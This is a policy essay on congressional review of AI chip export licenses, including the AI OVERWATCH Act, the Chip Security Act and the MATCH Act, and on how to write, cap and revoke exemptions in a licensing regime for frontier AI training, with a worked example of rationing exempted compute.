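OFAC publishes its general licenses in full but, like BIS, keeps its specific licenses private. However, no law like section 1761(h) exempts all of OFAC's license records from public disclosure. The *New York Times* got the records for its story on chewing gum and hot sauce by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. A similar suit for chip license records would almost certainly fail.

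### How Congress reviews arms sales and sanctions relief

Since 1976 the Arms Export Control Act has required the executive branch to notify Congress before it approves a large arms sale. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that most of the useful review happens before the formal notice. The State Department tells the committees about the sale in confidence, usually 20 to 40 days before the notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and examine the buyer. If a committee's chair or senior minority member places a "hold" on the sale, the department generally waits and negotiates.

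The formal notice then starts a 30-day period (15 days for NATO members and some other allies) in which Congress can pass a joint resolution to stop the sale. The president can skip the wait by certifying an emergency, as the Trump administration did in 2019 for sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries. Holds have no legal force, and in February 2025 the administration ignored one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in sales to Israel.

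Congress borrowed this design for sanctions. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 barred President Obama from lifting sanctions passed by Congress while it studied the nuclear deal. The Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act of 2017 placed a similar restriction on easing Russia sanctions. It covers waivers, the removal of sanctions, and any license that "significantly alters" American policy toward Russia, but not routine licenses. The president's own officials make the initial decision about which licenses are routine.

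Other laws require the president to make a written finding. For example, the president can waive the ban on sending arms to state sponsors of terrorism by finding that a transaction is "essential to the national security interests of the United States" and notifying Congress. This requirement forces someone to take responsibility for the waiver, but it may not change the decision if nobody outside the executive branch can test the finding.

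### Why stopping an exemption takes two-thirds

The case that made these resolutions so hard to use was itself about an exemption. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student from Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. The law let the attorney general suspend a deportation that would cause extreme hardship, and let either house of Congress cancel the suspension on its own. In 1975 the House canceled the suspensions for Chadha and five other people.

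In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not overturn an executive decision by its own vote. A vote that changes someone's legal rights is legislation, so both houses must pass it and send it to the president. Before the ruling, the two houses could together block an arms sale without the president's signature. Congress replaced that procedure with a joint resolution in 1986.

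A president who wants a sale will normally veto a resolution against it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators are enough to save the sale. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions against arms sales, none of which blocked a sale.

Congress came closest to blocking a sale in 1986, when both houses voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution but responded to the opposition by removing the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, so the rest of the sale went ahead.

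| Law or bill | What Congress reviews | Waiting period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Export Control Act | Large arms sales | 30 days, or 15 for close allies | No resolution has blocked a sale |
| Iran law of 2015 | The nuclear agreement | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 58 senators voted to advance a resolution and 60 were needed |
| Russia law of 2017 | Major sanctions relief | 30 days, or 60 in summer | The attempt to save sanctions on Rusal also fell short of 60 |
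| AI OVERWATCH Act, House text of June 2026 | Each license for a covered chip | 30 days, or 60 in summer | Not yet law |

The Iran and Rusal resolutions never reached the president because opponents blocked them under the Senate's 60-vote rule. Resolutions of disapproval do succeed when the president agrees with them. In 2017 Congress passed more than a dozen to cancel Obama-era regulations, and President Trump signed them all.

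Congress could avoid the veto problem by requiring its own approval for each export. The U.S. House of Representatives' *No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act of 2025* would bar any export of an advanced AI chip to China unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. A simple majority in either house could then block a sale by withholding approval. In practice this would come close to a ban, since few legislators would want to vote for a sale to a named Chinese buyer.

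### What the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban

The AI OVERWATCH Act would apply the arms-sale model to chips. Mast introduced it in December 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales, and his committee approved a revised version 42 to 2 in January. In June he offered a later version for the annual defense bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), divides data-center chips into "restricted" and "covered" ones.

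Commerce would have to refuse every license to send a restricted chip to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent there. The secretary of state could add other arms-embargoed countries. A chip is restricted if it has a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips are well above the 21,000 limit. The H200 meets neither test, with a TPP of 15,832 and a density of about 19.

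For chips that first go on sale after January 1, 2026, the limits are much lower and match those that BIS set in October 2023. NVIDIA therefore could not design a new chip to fit just under 21,000 TPP. It could still design one like the H20, below the 2023 limits, but fast memory would make that a covered chip. (The H20 reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the bill covers chips from 1,400.)

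The act has no waiver for emergencies. Khawam finds this defensible because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending advanced chips to China or Iran.

The length of the ban has changed during negotiations. The June text has no end date, though it would let BIS change the limits two years after the administration gives Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. In July the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that the Senate's version cut the ban from two years to 18 months. In an announcement reprinted in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the office of Banks, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, describes the ban as affirming Trump's own policy.

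### Which licenses would go to Congress

H200s and other covered chips would need a specific license, because the act forbids general licenses for these buyers. At least 30 days before approving one, BIS would send the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees the application and the proposed license. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans or the American lead in total computing power.

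The certificate about the buyer would be the hardest to issue. BIS would have to confirm that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the buyer has not supported a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and never will, and that the government has no information to the contrary. An official would struggle to sign this honestly for Tencent or Alibaba while both are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The certification requirement could therefore block more sales than the power to vote on them would.

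A short deadline weakens that power. Under the June text, a resolution has to become law within 30 days. The president can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, which leaves Congress less than three weeks to pass it and override a veto. The Iran and Russia laws extended the wait by 12 days once a resolution passed and by another 10 after a veto. Congress could pass an ordinary law later, but the chips might have shipped by then.

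The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), Mast's original bill, included special procedures to bring a resolution to a vote quickly. The June text drops them, so Senate leaders could decline to schedule a vote. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks introduced in April with Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four others, keeps the 30-day wait but does not provide for a joint resolution.

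The public would still learn little about licenses. The Pentagon posts notices of major government-to-government arms sales online, but the chip bill doesn't require this for chip licenses. Outsiders would usually learn of a license only if a legislator opposed it through a joint resolution, and the bill lets that resolution name only the buyer, the quantity and the type of chip.

The act would also terminate every existing license to supply covered chips to these buyers. This would cancel permission for chips that have not shipped, but it could not bring back those already in Shenzhen. Its effect on the stock in Hong Kong is unclear.

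### The act's own exemption

The same bill would let "trusted" American companies send covered chips to their own data centers in most of the world without a license. The chips could not go to Macau, Hong Kong or an arms-embargoed country, and the company or its subsidiary would have to keep ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company would need to meet security standards and know its customers. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company, and it could not put most of its computing power abroad.

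These are sensible conditions, but the exemption would be very large. A company with the equivalent of a million H200s could place almost half of them abroad, and none would go through the 30-day review. The bill also provides for annual "audit or attestation requirements", so BIS could let a company attest to its own compliance. Requiring an outside audit would make the exemption much safer.

### Tracking chips and matching controls

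Two other bills accompany the AI OVERWATCH Act. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the text of the Chip Security Act as another *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Within a year, Commerce would have to require a way to check whether exported AI chips had gone to a forbidden destination. Acceptable methods would include software that estimates a chip's location, inspections of the data center, and regular statements from a trusted company. The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to the chip. Commerce could keep a register of where each product is and who uses it.

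The tracking bill also contains a waiver. Commerce could drop any requirement after finding, among other things, that tracking unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Because the bill applies section 1761(h), the public would not ordinarily see the register.

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a rule that would require companies such as ASML to get American permission.

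On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding all three bills to the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this his first sign of support. According to Faisal, Scott was the last legislator whose approval the measures needed, and the version he accepted includes the ban of at least 18 months and gives Congress 30 days to block other licenses. It also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

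The measures were still not law on December 6, when Banks's office released remarks in which he urged the Senate to pass them without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Their chances are good if they stay in the final text, because the defense bill nearly always passes. NVIDIA successfully lobbied to remove a related measure from the previous year's bill. This time, the company had already announced that its cloud customers outside the United States must use software that can track chips for government audits, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is unworkable.

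### Why courts rarely review a license

WAIT could go to court to make the FCC explain why it had refused a waiver, but a chip exporter generally cannot do the same with BIS. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's work from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. The exporter can appeal within the Commerce Department. In court, it would have to argue that BIS violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its legal powers, and such claims are difficult to win.

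Challenging an approval is harder still. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury, but everyone shares the risk that chips will strengthen a foreign military. Even if Congress repealed section 1762, most lawsuits would probably come from companies that wanted more licenses.

A lawsuit can still add to political pressure. In June 2026 the government put export controls on Anthropic's models, including Fable 5. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that a legal technology company sued and that legislators from both parties demanded to know the legal basis. Commerce withdrew the controls by the end of the month, but with so much opposition at once, it is hard to know how much the lawsuit mattered.

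Courts can review sanctions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but they defer heavily to OFAC. Oleg Deripaska sued to have his sanctions lifted and lost in the D.C. Circuit in 2022. Similar review of chip licenses would probably change few outcomes, though BIS would have to keep a record good enough to justify its decisions to a judge.

### What inspectors general can and cannot do

Inspectors general investigate the departments they belong to and can read license files that outsiders cannot. A 1999 law required the inspectors general of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to review controls on sensitive technology every year until 2007. Regular reviews of chip licenses could show whether officials checked the buyers that NVIDIA named, or why every application got the same "low" risk rating.

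An inspector general can recommend that officials withdraw a license but cannot withdraw it. The State Department's inspector general examined the emergency arms sales of 2019 and reported in 2020 that the department had followed the legal procedure, but did not judge whether there had been a real emergency. The report also found that the department had approved more than 4,000 smaller transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, worth about $11 billion in total, each below the threshold for notifying Congress. The AI OVERWATCH Act avoids that problem by setting no minimum order size for notification.

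Inspectors general also depend on the president, who can remove them. Trump dismissed the State Department's inspector general in May 2020, while that review was under way. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 more, including those at State, Defense and Energy, the departments that review chip licenses with Commerce. GAO is better protected because it works for Congress, but it too can only recommend changes.

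### Delay, business secrets and political votes

Companies object that review by Congress would slow down sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act would add 30 days to a process that, by NVIDIA's account, took more than half a year for the H200. This is a burden, but BIS could save more time by meeting its existing 90-day limit. Thirty days may also be too short for Congress. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year under its January 2026 policy, or roughly two a week, and each committee would have to assess the military ties of a foreign company within a month. Khawam doubts the informal talks that make arms reviews work would develop under an administration that opposes the law.

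The worry about business secrets is easier to address. Committees already have access to the records, and the bill limits what a resolution can reveal. With so few sellers and large buyers, even a quantity and a name could help a competitor, but the six-month delay that the National Academies panel suggested for CoCom would largely solve that. The delays in 2021 and 2026 were about that long, but publication depended on a committee choosing to act.

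Some critics also argue that Congress would be interfering with the president's control of foreign policy. David Sacks answered "Correct" to a post calling the bill an attack on presidential authority. This objection is legally weak because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and BIS can license exports only because Congress passed a law allowing it. Several conservative influencers claimed that the bill would let the House Democratic leader "greenlight" sales to China, but it would only let Congress block sales, and only by passing a law.

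A better objection is that legislators are poor judges of technical questions. They may vote on how a buyer's name sounds, or on which company has donated to them. But blocking a license would usually take two-thirds of both houses, so such votes would seldom decide anything. Technical limits written into the statute are a greater risk, because if nobody else can correct them, Congress has to pass another law. Khawam would rather send even the most advanced chips through notice and review, so that the rule could adapt as technology changed. That would leave the decision largely with the administration that approved the H200 sales. A ban that expires after 18 months is a reasonable compromise. Congress would have to decide again while the restricted chips were still fairly new, whereas satellite makers waited more than 13 years.

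## How to write exemptions into licenses for AI compute and training

Export licenses decide who may own advanced chips, but they have little effect on what American developers do with them at home, where no federal law requires permission to train a model. Three bills before Congress in December 2026 would give the government more control over frontier models, and an American research group has drafted a treaty that would ban large training runs. Whoever ran such a regime would get requests for exemptions almost immediately.

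### What the American proposals leave out

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed safety standards for the most capable models, registration of the companies building them, and enforcement, which might include requiring a license to deploy such a model and perhaps to develop one. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work. Less capable models would stay outside the system, and the paper proposes no waivers for the models inside it.

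The US government has since come close to licensing without a law. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly rejected mandatory licensing. But that summer, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers this government approval in practice. The partners in effect had an exemption, although no statute required one.

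Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would largely write this practice into law, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff announced the bill on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. A release license does not by itself control how a company trains a model or uses it internally, so a company could do both before it needed one.

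The FRONTIER Act is less strict. Its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to publish reports and disclose serious incidents. Large developers would also have to register every year, and the largest would have to hire an auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The official summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) lists no waiver that a university, a start-up or a publisher of open models could apply for. The exemptions are in the definitions, where they are easy to miss.

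One bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government." The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and no other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Read literally, the bill would not let the Secretary stop a model because of what the military was lawfully doing with it.

The bill also defines a "large" developer as one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Counting spending improves on California's revenue test, but because a company has to meet both conditions, a laboratory that had spent $9 billion and earned $40 million would have only the lightest duties. The bill also counts the revenue and spending of affiliates, but it defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". The usual legal wording covers direct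 control as well. Without it, a company could argue that a subsidiary it owns directly does not count. A court might well reject that argument, but Congress could prevent it by adding a few words.

The July text also lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though the department would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

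The bill's emergency orders have better time limits than most of its exemptions. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding, and Congress would receive each order. But these limits apply to the restriction, so the developer could resume work if officials did nothing, whereas under a license with an expiry date it would have to stop. Trahan has since revised the bill, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

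The SAFE AI Act would go furthest of the three. Hashim and colleagues explain that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow or how many resources go into developing a model. Those resources could include computing power. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but no exemptions.

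The draft's timetable contains a very large exemption, because most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would need only about 7 × 10^25 by then. Emergency powers would be available almost immediately, which partly makes up for the delay.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply to have federal regulations waived for two years at a time, for up to ten years. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls it "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". If Congress passed it alongside a licensing law, a developer might use the waivers to avoid regulations issued under that law. A licensing law should therefore state that only its own exemptions apply.

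### Treaties and bans

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered DeepSeek's V3, whose training used about three times the limit.

Even this draft would let the treaty's governing body exempt work such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, including training runs above the limit if inspectors oversaw them. The examples do not include military AI. The list is sensible, but the field a model is built for does not reliably show what it can do. A very large model trained on medical literature could also learn a lot of biology that is useful for weapons. The draft would be safer if the governing body had to approve each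 run above the limit instead of a whole field.

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes an American bill from September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry. The ban would still need a definition of superintelligence, and any model just outside that definition would be exempt without anyone applying for an exemption.

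### The requests a licensing body would get

**Academic research.** Universities have no product to protect when they study large models, and they publish what they find. But a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 35 million hours of H200 time at 40% of peak speed, or $70 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Few universities could pay that, so a company would often fund the run, and it might want the finished model. The exemption should require the university to keep the parameters, publish its results and disclose who paid. The sponsor should get no commercial rights to the model.

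**Safety research.** Some dangerous behavior may appear only in very capable models, and researchers cannot test a safeguard against it on a small one. This is probably the best argument for any exemption, but the exemption is easy to abuse because research on controlling a more capable model usually starts with building one. Applicants should have to state their question in advance, explain why an existing model could not answer it, and keep the new model in a secure facility and out of products. The July FRONTIER text has a narrower version of this exemption. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model does not count as deploying it, so the developer can have it tested before publishing a report. A limit on the number of testers would keep companies from describing a commercial launch as an evaluation.

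**Defense.** A government that suspects its rivals of training in secret will want to do the same, and it may need advanced models to find weaknesses in its own networks. But a developer could use a defense contract to avoid licensing a model it also sells to the public, and secrecy makes this hard to detect. Military training runs should count against the same cap as all others, and inspectors with security clearances should confirm their size. The developer should need an ordinary license before selling the model commercially.

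**Small firms.** A company with 30 employees may have to spend as much on a license application as one with 30,000. But a company with few employees could be a front for a larger one or have billions of dollars from investors, so officials should judge size by spending on computing power, including spending by affiliates and by any investor that will receive the model. Small firms could get a shorter form and help with testing, but face the same limits as large firms on what they train.

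Anyone can inspect and adapt an open model, whose parameters are public. This helps researchers and gives customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. Publication also gives the model to buyers who cannot legally import the chips that trained it, and nobody can recall the model once it is public. A developer of open models could reasonably be exempt from some paperwork, as in Europe, but it should have to pass the safety tests before publishing.

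A developer may have lawfully started a training run and spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it before the rules change. If the exemption covers every run that starts before the law takes effect, companies will rush to start runs and may keep adding new stages to them for years. The exemption should cover only runs that had begun when lawmakers announced the rule, and only up to the total amount of training that the developer had already planned and can document. A developer that has to stop need not lose its work, since developers regularly save a model's parameters during training. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25, 2026.

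Most emergency exemptions should cover access to existing models rather than training, because using an existing model would nearly always be faster. A better model might save lives in a pandemic or a major cyberattack, but even 100,000 H200s would need about 15 days to train one with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, before any testing. Officials will also be tempted to call a competitor's progress an emergency. A 45-day limit like the one in the FRONTIER Act would suit emergency exemptions, with a public explanation afterward.

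### What the license should contain

Most of the provisions a licensing law needs follow from something that worked or failed in an earlier regime.

| Provision | What to write into the law | The earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | A fixed yearly total of exempted FLOP, and a ceiling on each run | The limit on H200 sales to China rose with American sales |
| Expiry | A final date, after which unused FLOP lapse | Huawei's temporary license ended on a date that BIS had announced three months ahead |
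| Published criteria and decisions | The test in a public rule, and each decision with reasons within six months | Secrecy at CoCom made allies suspect American motives |
| Technical panel | Engineers assess need and size, and the deciding official explains any departure from their advice | Experts assessed methyl bromide requests, but governments decided |
| Cost of use | The developer gives up something of comparable value | Governments used the trade escape clause, which required compensation, far less than antidumping duties |
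| Reporting | Monthly totals for each run, including who paid and who receives the model | General License 46E requires reports on Venezuelan oil sold to third countries |
| Revocation | A list of breaches after which the official must withdraw the permit | The court in WAIT's case expected a permission to create a vested interest |

The hardest of these to get right is what a developer must give up to use an exemption. A fee would mean little to a company that spends billions of dollars on training. The July FRONTIER text would fine a large developer $10,000 a day for failing to register. That comes to $3.65 million a year, or about 1% of what the smallest company in this class spends on AI. Violations of the text's other reporting and auditing rules could cost up to $1 million a day, and violations of an emergency order up to $10 million a day. It would be better for a developer that wants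 an exempted run to give up the same number of FLOP from its other licensed training. Applicants with no other training to give up could instead let outside researchers study the model.

A panel needs staff who can tell whether a training run is larger than necessary. If two engineers spent three weeks on each of 40 requests, the work would take 240 engineer-weeks a year, or about five full-time engineers. That is affordable, but Congress has to provide for it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, complains that the bill establishes the office responsible for nearly all its rules in one line among the definitions.

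The bill does contain a good model for the panel. Groups of experts would advise the department on issuing and revoking auditors' licenses. The bill also lists findings that would require the department to revoke a license, such as an auditor's methods becoming obsolete. A similar list for exemptions would help officials withstand pressure from a company that had broken the terms of its exemption, because they would be required to revoke it.

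Courts would probably protect applicants better than they would protect everyone else. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft bill under negotiation in September that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. An overly generous exemption would rarely reach a judge, so one member of the panel could have the job of arguing against each request.

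### Taking a permission back

If a developer rents computing power, the cloud company can cut off the developer's access and keep the saved parameters from leaving the data center. A permit to train on the developer's own chips is a little harder to withdraw, because officials have to order the developer to stop and then check that it has. But the chips are in a known building under the courts' jurisdiction, and a large training run lasts long enough for an order to stop it before it finishes.

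On 10,000 H200s, a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 146 days. If officials revoke the permit on day 30, they prevent about four-fifths of the computation. By day 120, they prevent less than a fifth, and the developer has most of a model. Even stopping the run halfway may not set the developer back for long. If better algorithms make training six times more efficient each year, the developer could make up for the lost half of the compute in under five months. Inspections should therefore come early in a run, and the permit should require the developer to seal or surrender its saved parameters upon revocation.

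None of this works well for chips already delivered abroad. The seller can only stop repairs and software updates. To stop the chips themselves, someone would have to collect them, which usually requires help from the government of the country where they are.

Software controls can help with models. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut them down. Developers can do this while a model runs on computers they control, but not once other people have copies of its parameters.

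### Rationing 10^27 FLOP

Suppose a regime bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP but allows 10^27 FLOP a year in exempted runs. About 80,000 H200s could perform that much in a year at 40% of their peak speed. Forty applicants each ask for a run of 5 × 10^25:

40 × 5 × 10^25 = 2 × 10^27 FLOP

This is twice the cap. The panel could approve the first 20 applications, but that would favor companies with lawyers ready on the first day. It could instead halve every request, giving each applicant 2.5 × 10^25, but applicants would soon learn to ask for more than they needed. If 39 of them doubled their requests the next year and one did not, a proportional cut would give each of the 39 about 2.5 × 10^25 and the honest one about 1.3 × 10^25.

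A better method is to examine what each run is for. The panel could refuse requests that an existing model would satisfy, reduce others to the smallest run that would answer the question, and rank the remaining requests. It should also set aside some compute for emergencies. In this invented example, it reserves 10^26 FLOP, approves 12 runs in full and cuts 15 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Type of request | Requests | Approved in full | Approved at 2 × 10^25 | Refused | FLOP used |
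|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| Academic research | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Small firms | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Defense | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Open models | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 × 10^26 |
| Runs under way | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Emergency reserve | | | | | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Total | 40 | 12 | 15 | 13 | 10^27 |

People would disagree about these choices, and the panel would sometimes be wrong. But applicants could see what the panel had chosen over their proposals, and they would gain little by exaggerating, because the panel would cut any run larger than its purpose required.

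A developer could avoid the exemption process by splitting its run. It could divide 5 × 10^25 FLOP into six stages of about 8.3 × 10^24, each starting from the previous stage's saved parameters. Every stage would be below 10^25, so none would need an exemption. If all 40 applicants did this, they would perform the full 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the official record would list no exempted runs.

Officials therefore have to add up all the computation behind a model. The July FRONTIER text counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, but does not mention the computation behind a larger model used as a teacher or behind separate models merged into one. A developer could also divide the stages of training among several companies, so the rule should cover anyone who contributes to a run or receives its parameters.

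The total compute used to train a model, including earlier training by other developers, should determine whether it needs an exemption, but the cap should count only what the applicant and its partners computed themselves. Suppose ten universities each use 2 × 10^24 FLOP to adapt the same open model, which another developer trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Each finished model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total and needs an exemption. Counting that total for every model would use up 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP of the cap, although the universities performed only 2 × 10^25 FLOP between them.

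The same cap would also let developers train more capable models every year as algorithms improved. To keep the capability of exempted models roughly constant, the regime would have to lower both the cap and the ceiling on each run.

### Objections from both sides

A cap on total compute makes sense if the harm grows with the amount of compute that exemptions release. But MIRI worries that a single superintelligent system could be catastrophic, in which case it would hardly matter that its training run used only 1% of the world's computing power. On this view, an exemption for defense would defeat the treaty's purpose, because the military would want exactly the models that the treaty exists to prevent. An exemption for the leading companies has the same problem, since they are the most likely to build such a system.

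This objection is right about the total, because without a ceiling on each run, one applicant could spend all 10^27 FLOP on a model with 20 times the compute the others had requested. A ceiling answers the objection only if it is safely below the point where the danger begins, and nobody knows where that is. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP leaves more room for error, but it would also ban many models that people already use without catastrophe.

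If a treaty allows no exemption for defense, governments might refuse to sign it, or might sign it and train in secret, and then no inspector would see the runs. A reasonable compromise is to let military developers keep a model's purpose secret but hold them to the same compute ceiling as everyone else. If a government will not accept that ceiling, the other parties have good reason to doubt that the treaty restrains it.

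Critics of licensing tend to worry that it will protect the largest companies, which already have lawyers, security teams and trained models, while a new competitor would need a license to catch up. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Under public licensing, the government would set the limits, but customers could still have the same few suppliers.

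How much a regime entrenches these companies depends on what it restricts. A training ceiling that applies to everyone stops the leaders from pulling further ahead, and smaller companies can approach it as algorithms improve. Expensive conditions entrench the leaders, because a large company can spread the cost over many more customers. Incumbents would also benefit if they could collect most of the exemptions, so the regime should limit each company and its affiliates to a share of the cap. At 10%, the limit would be 10^26 FLOP, or two of the runs in the example.

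Allowing small firms to train above the ceiling would help competition, but a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small firm builds it. Governments could instead pay for small applicants' safety tests and give these firms access to public computing power for runs that need no exemption.
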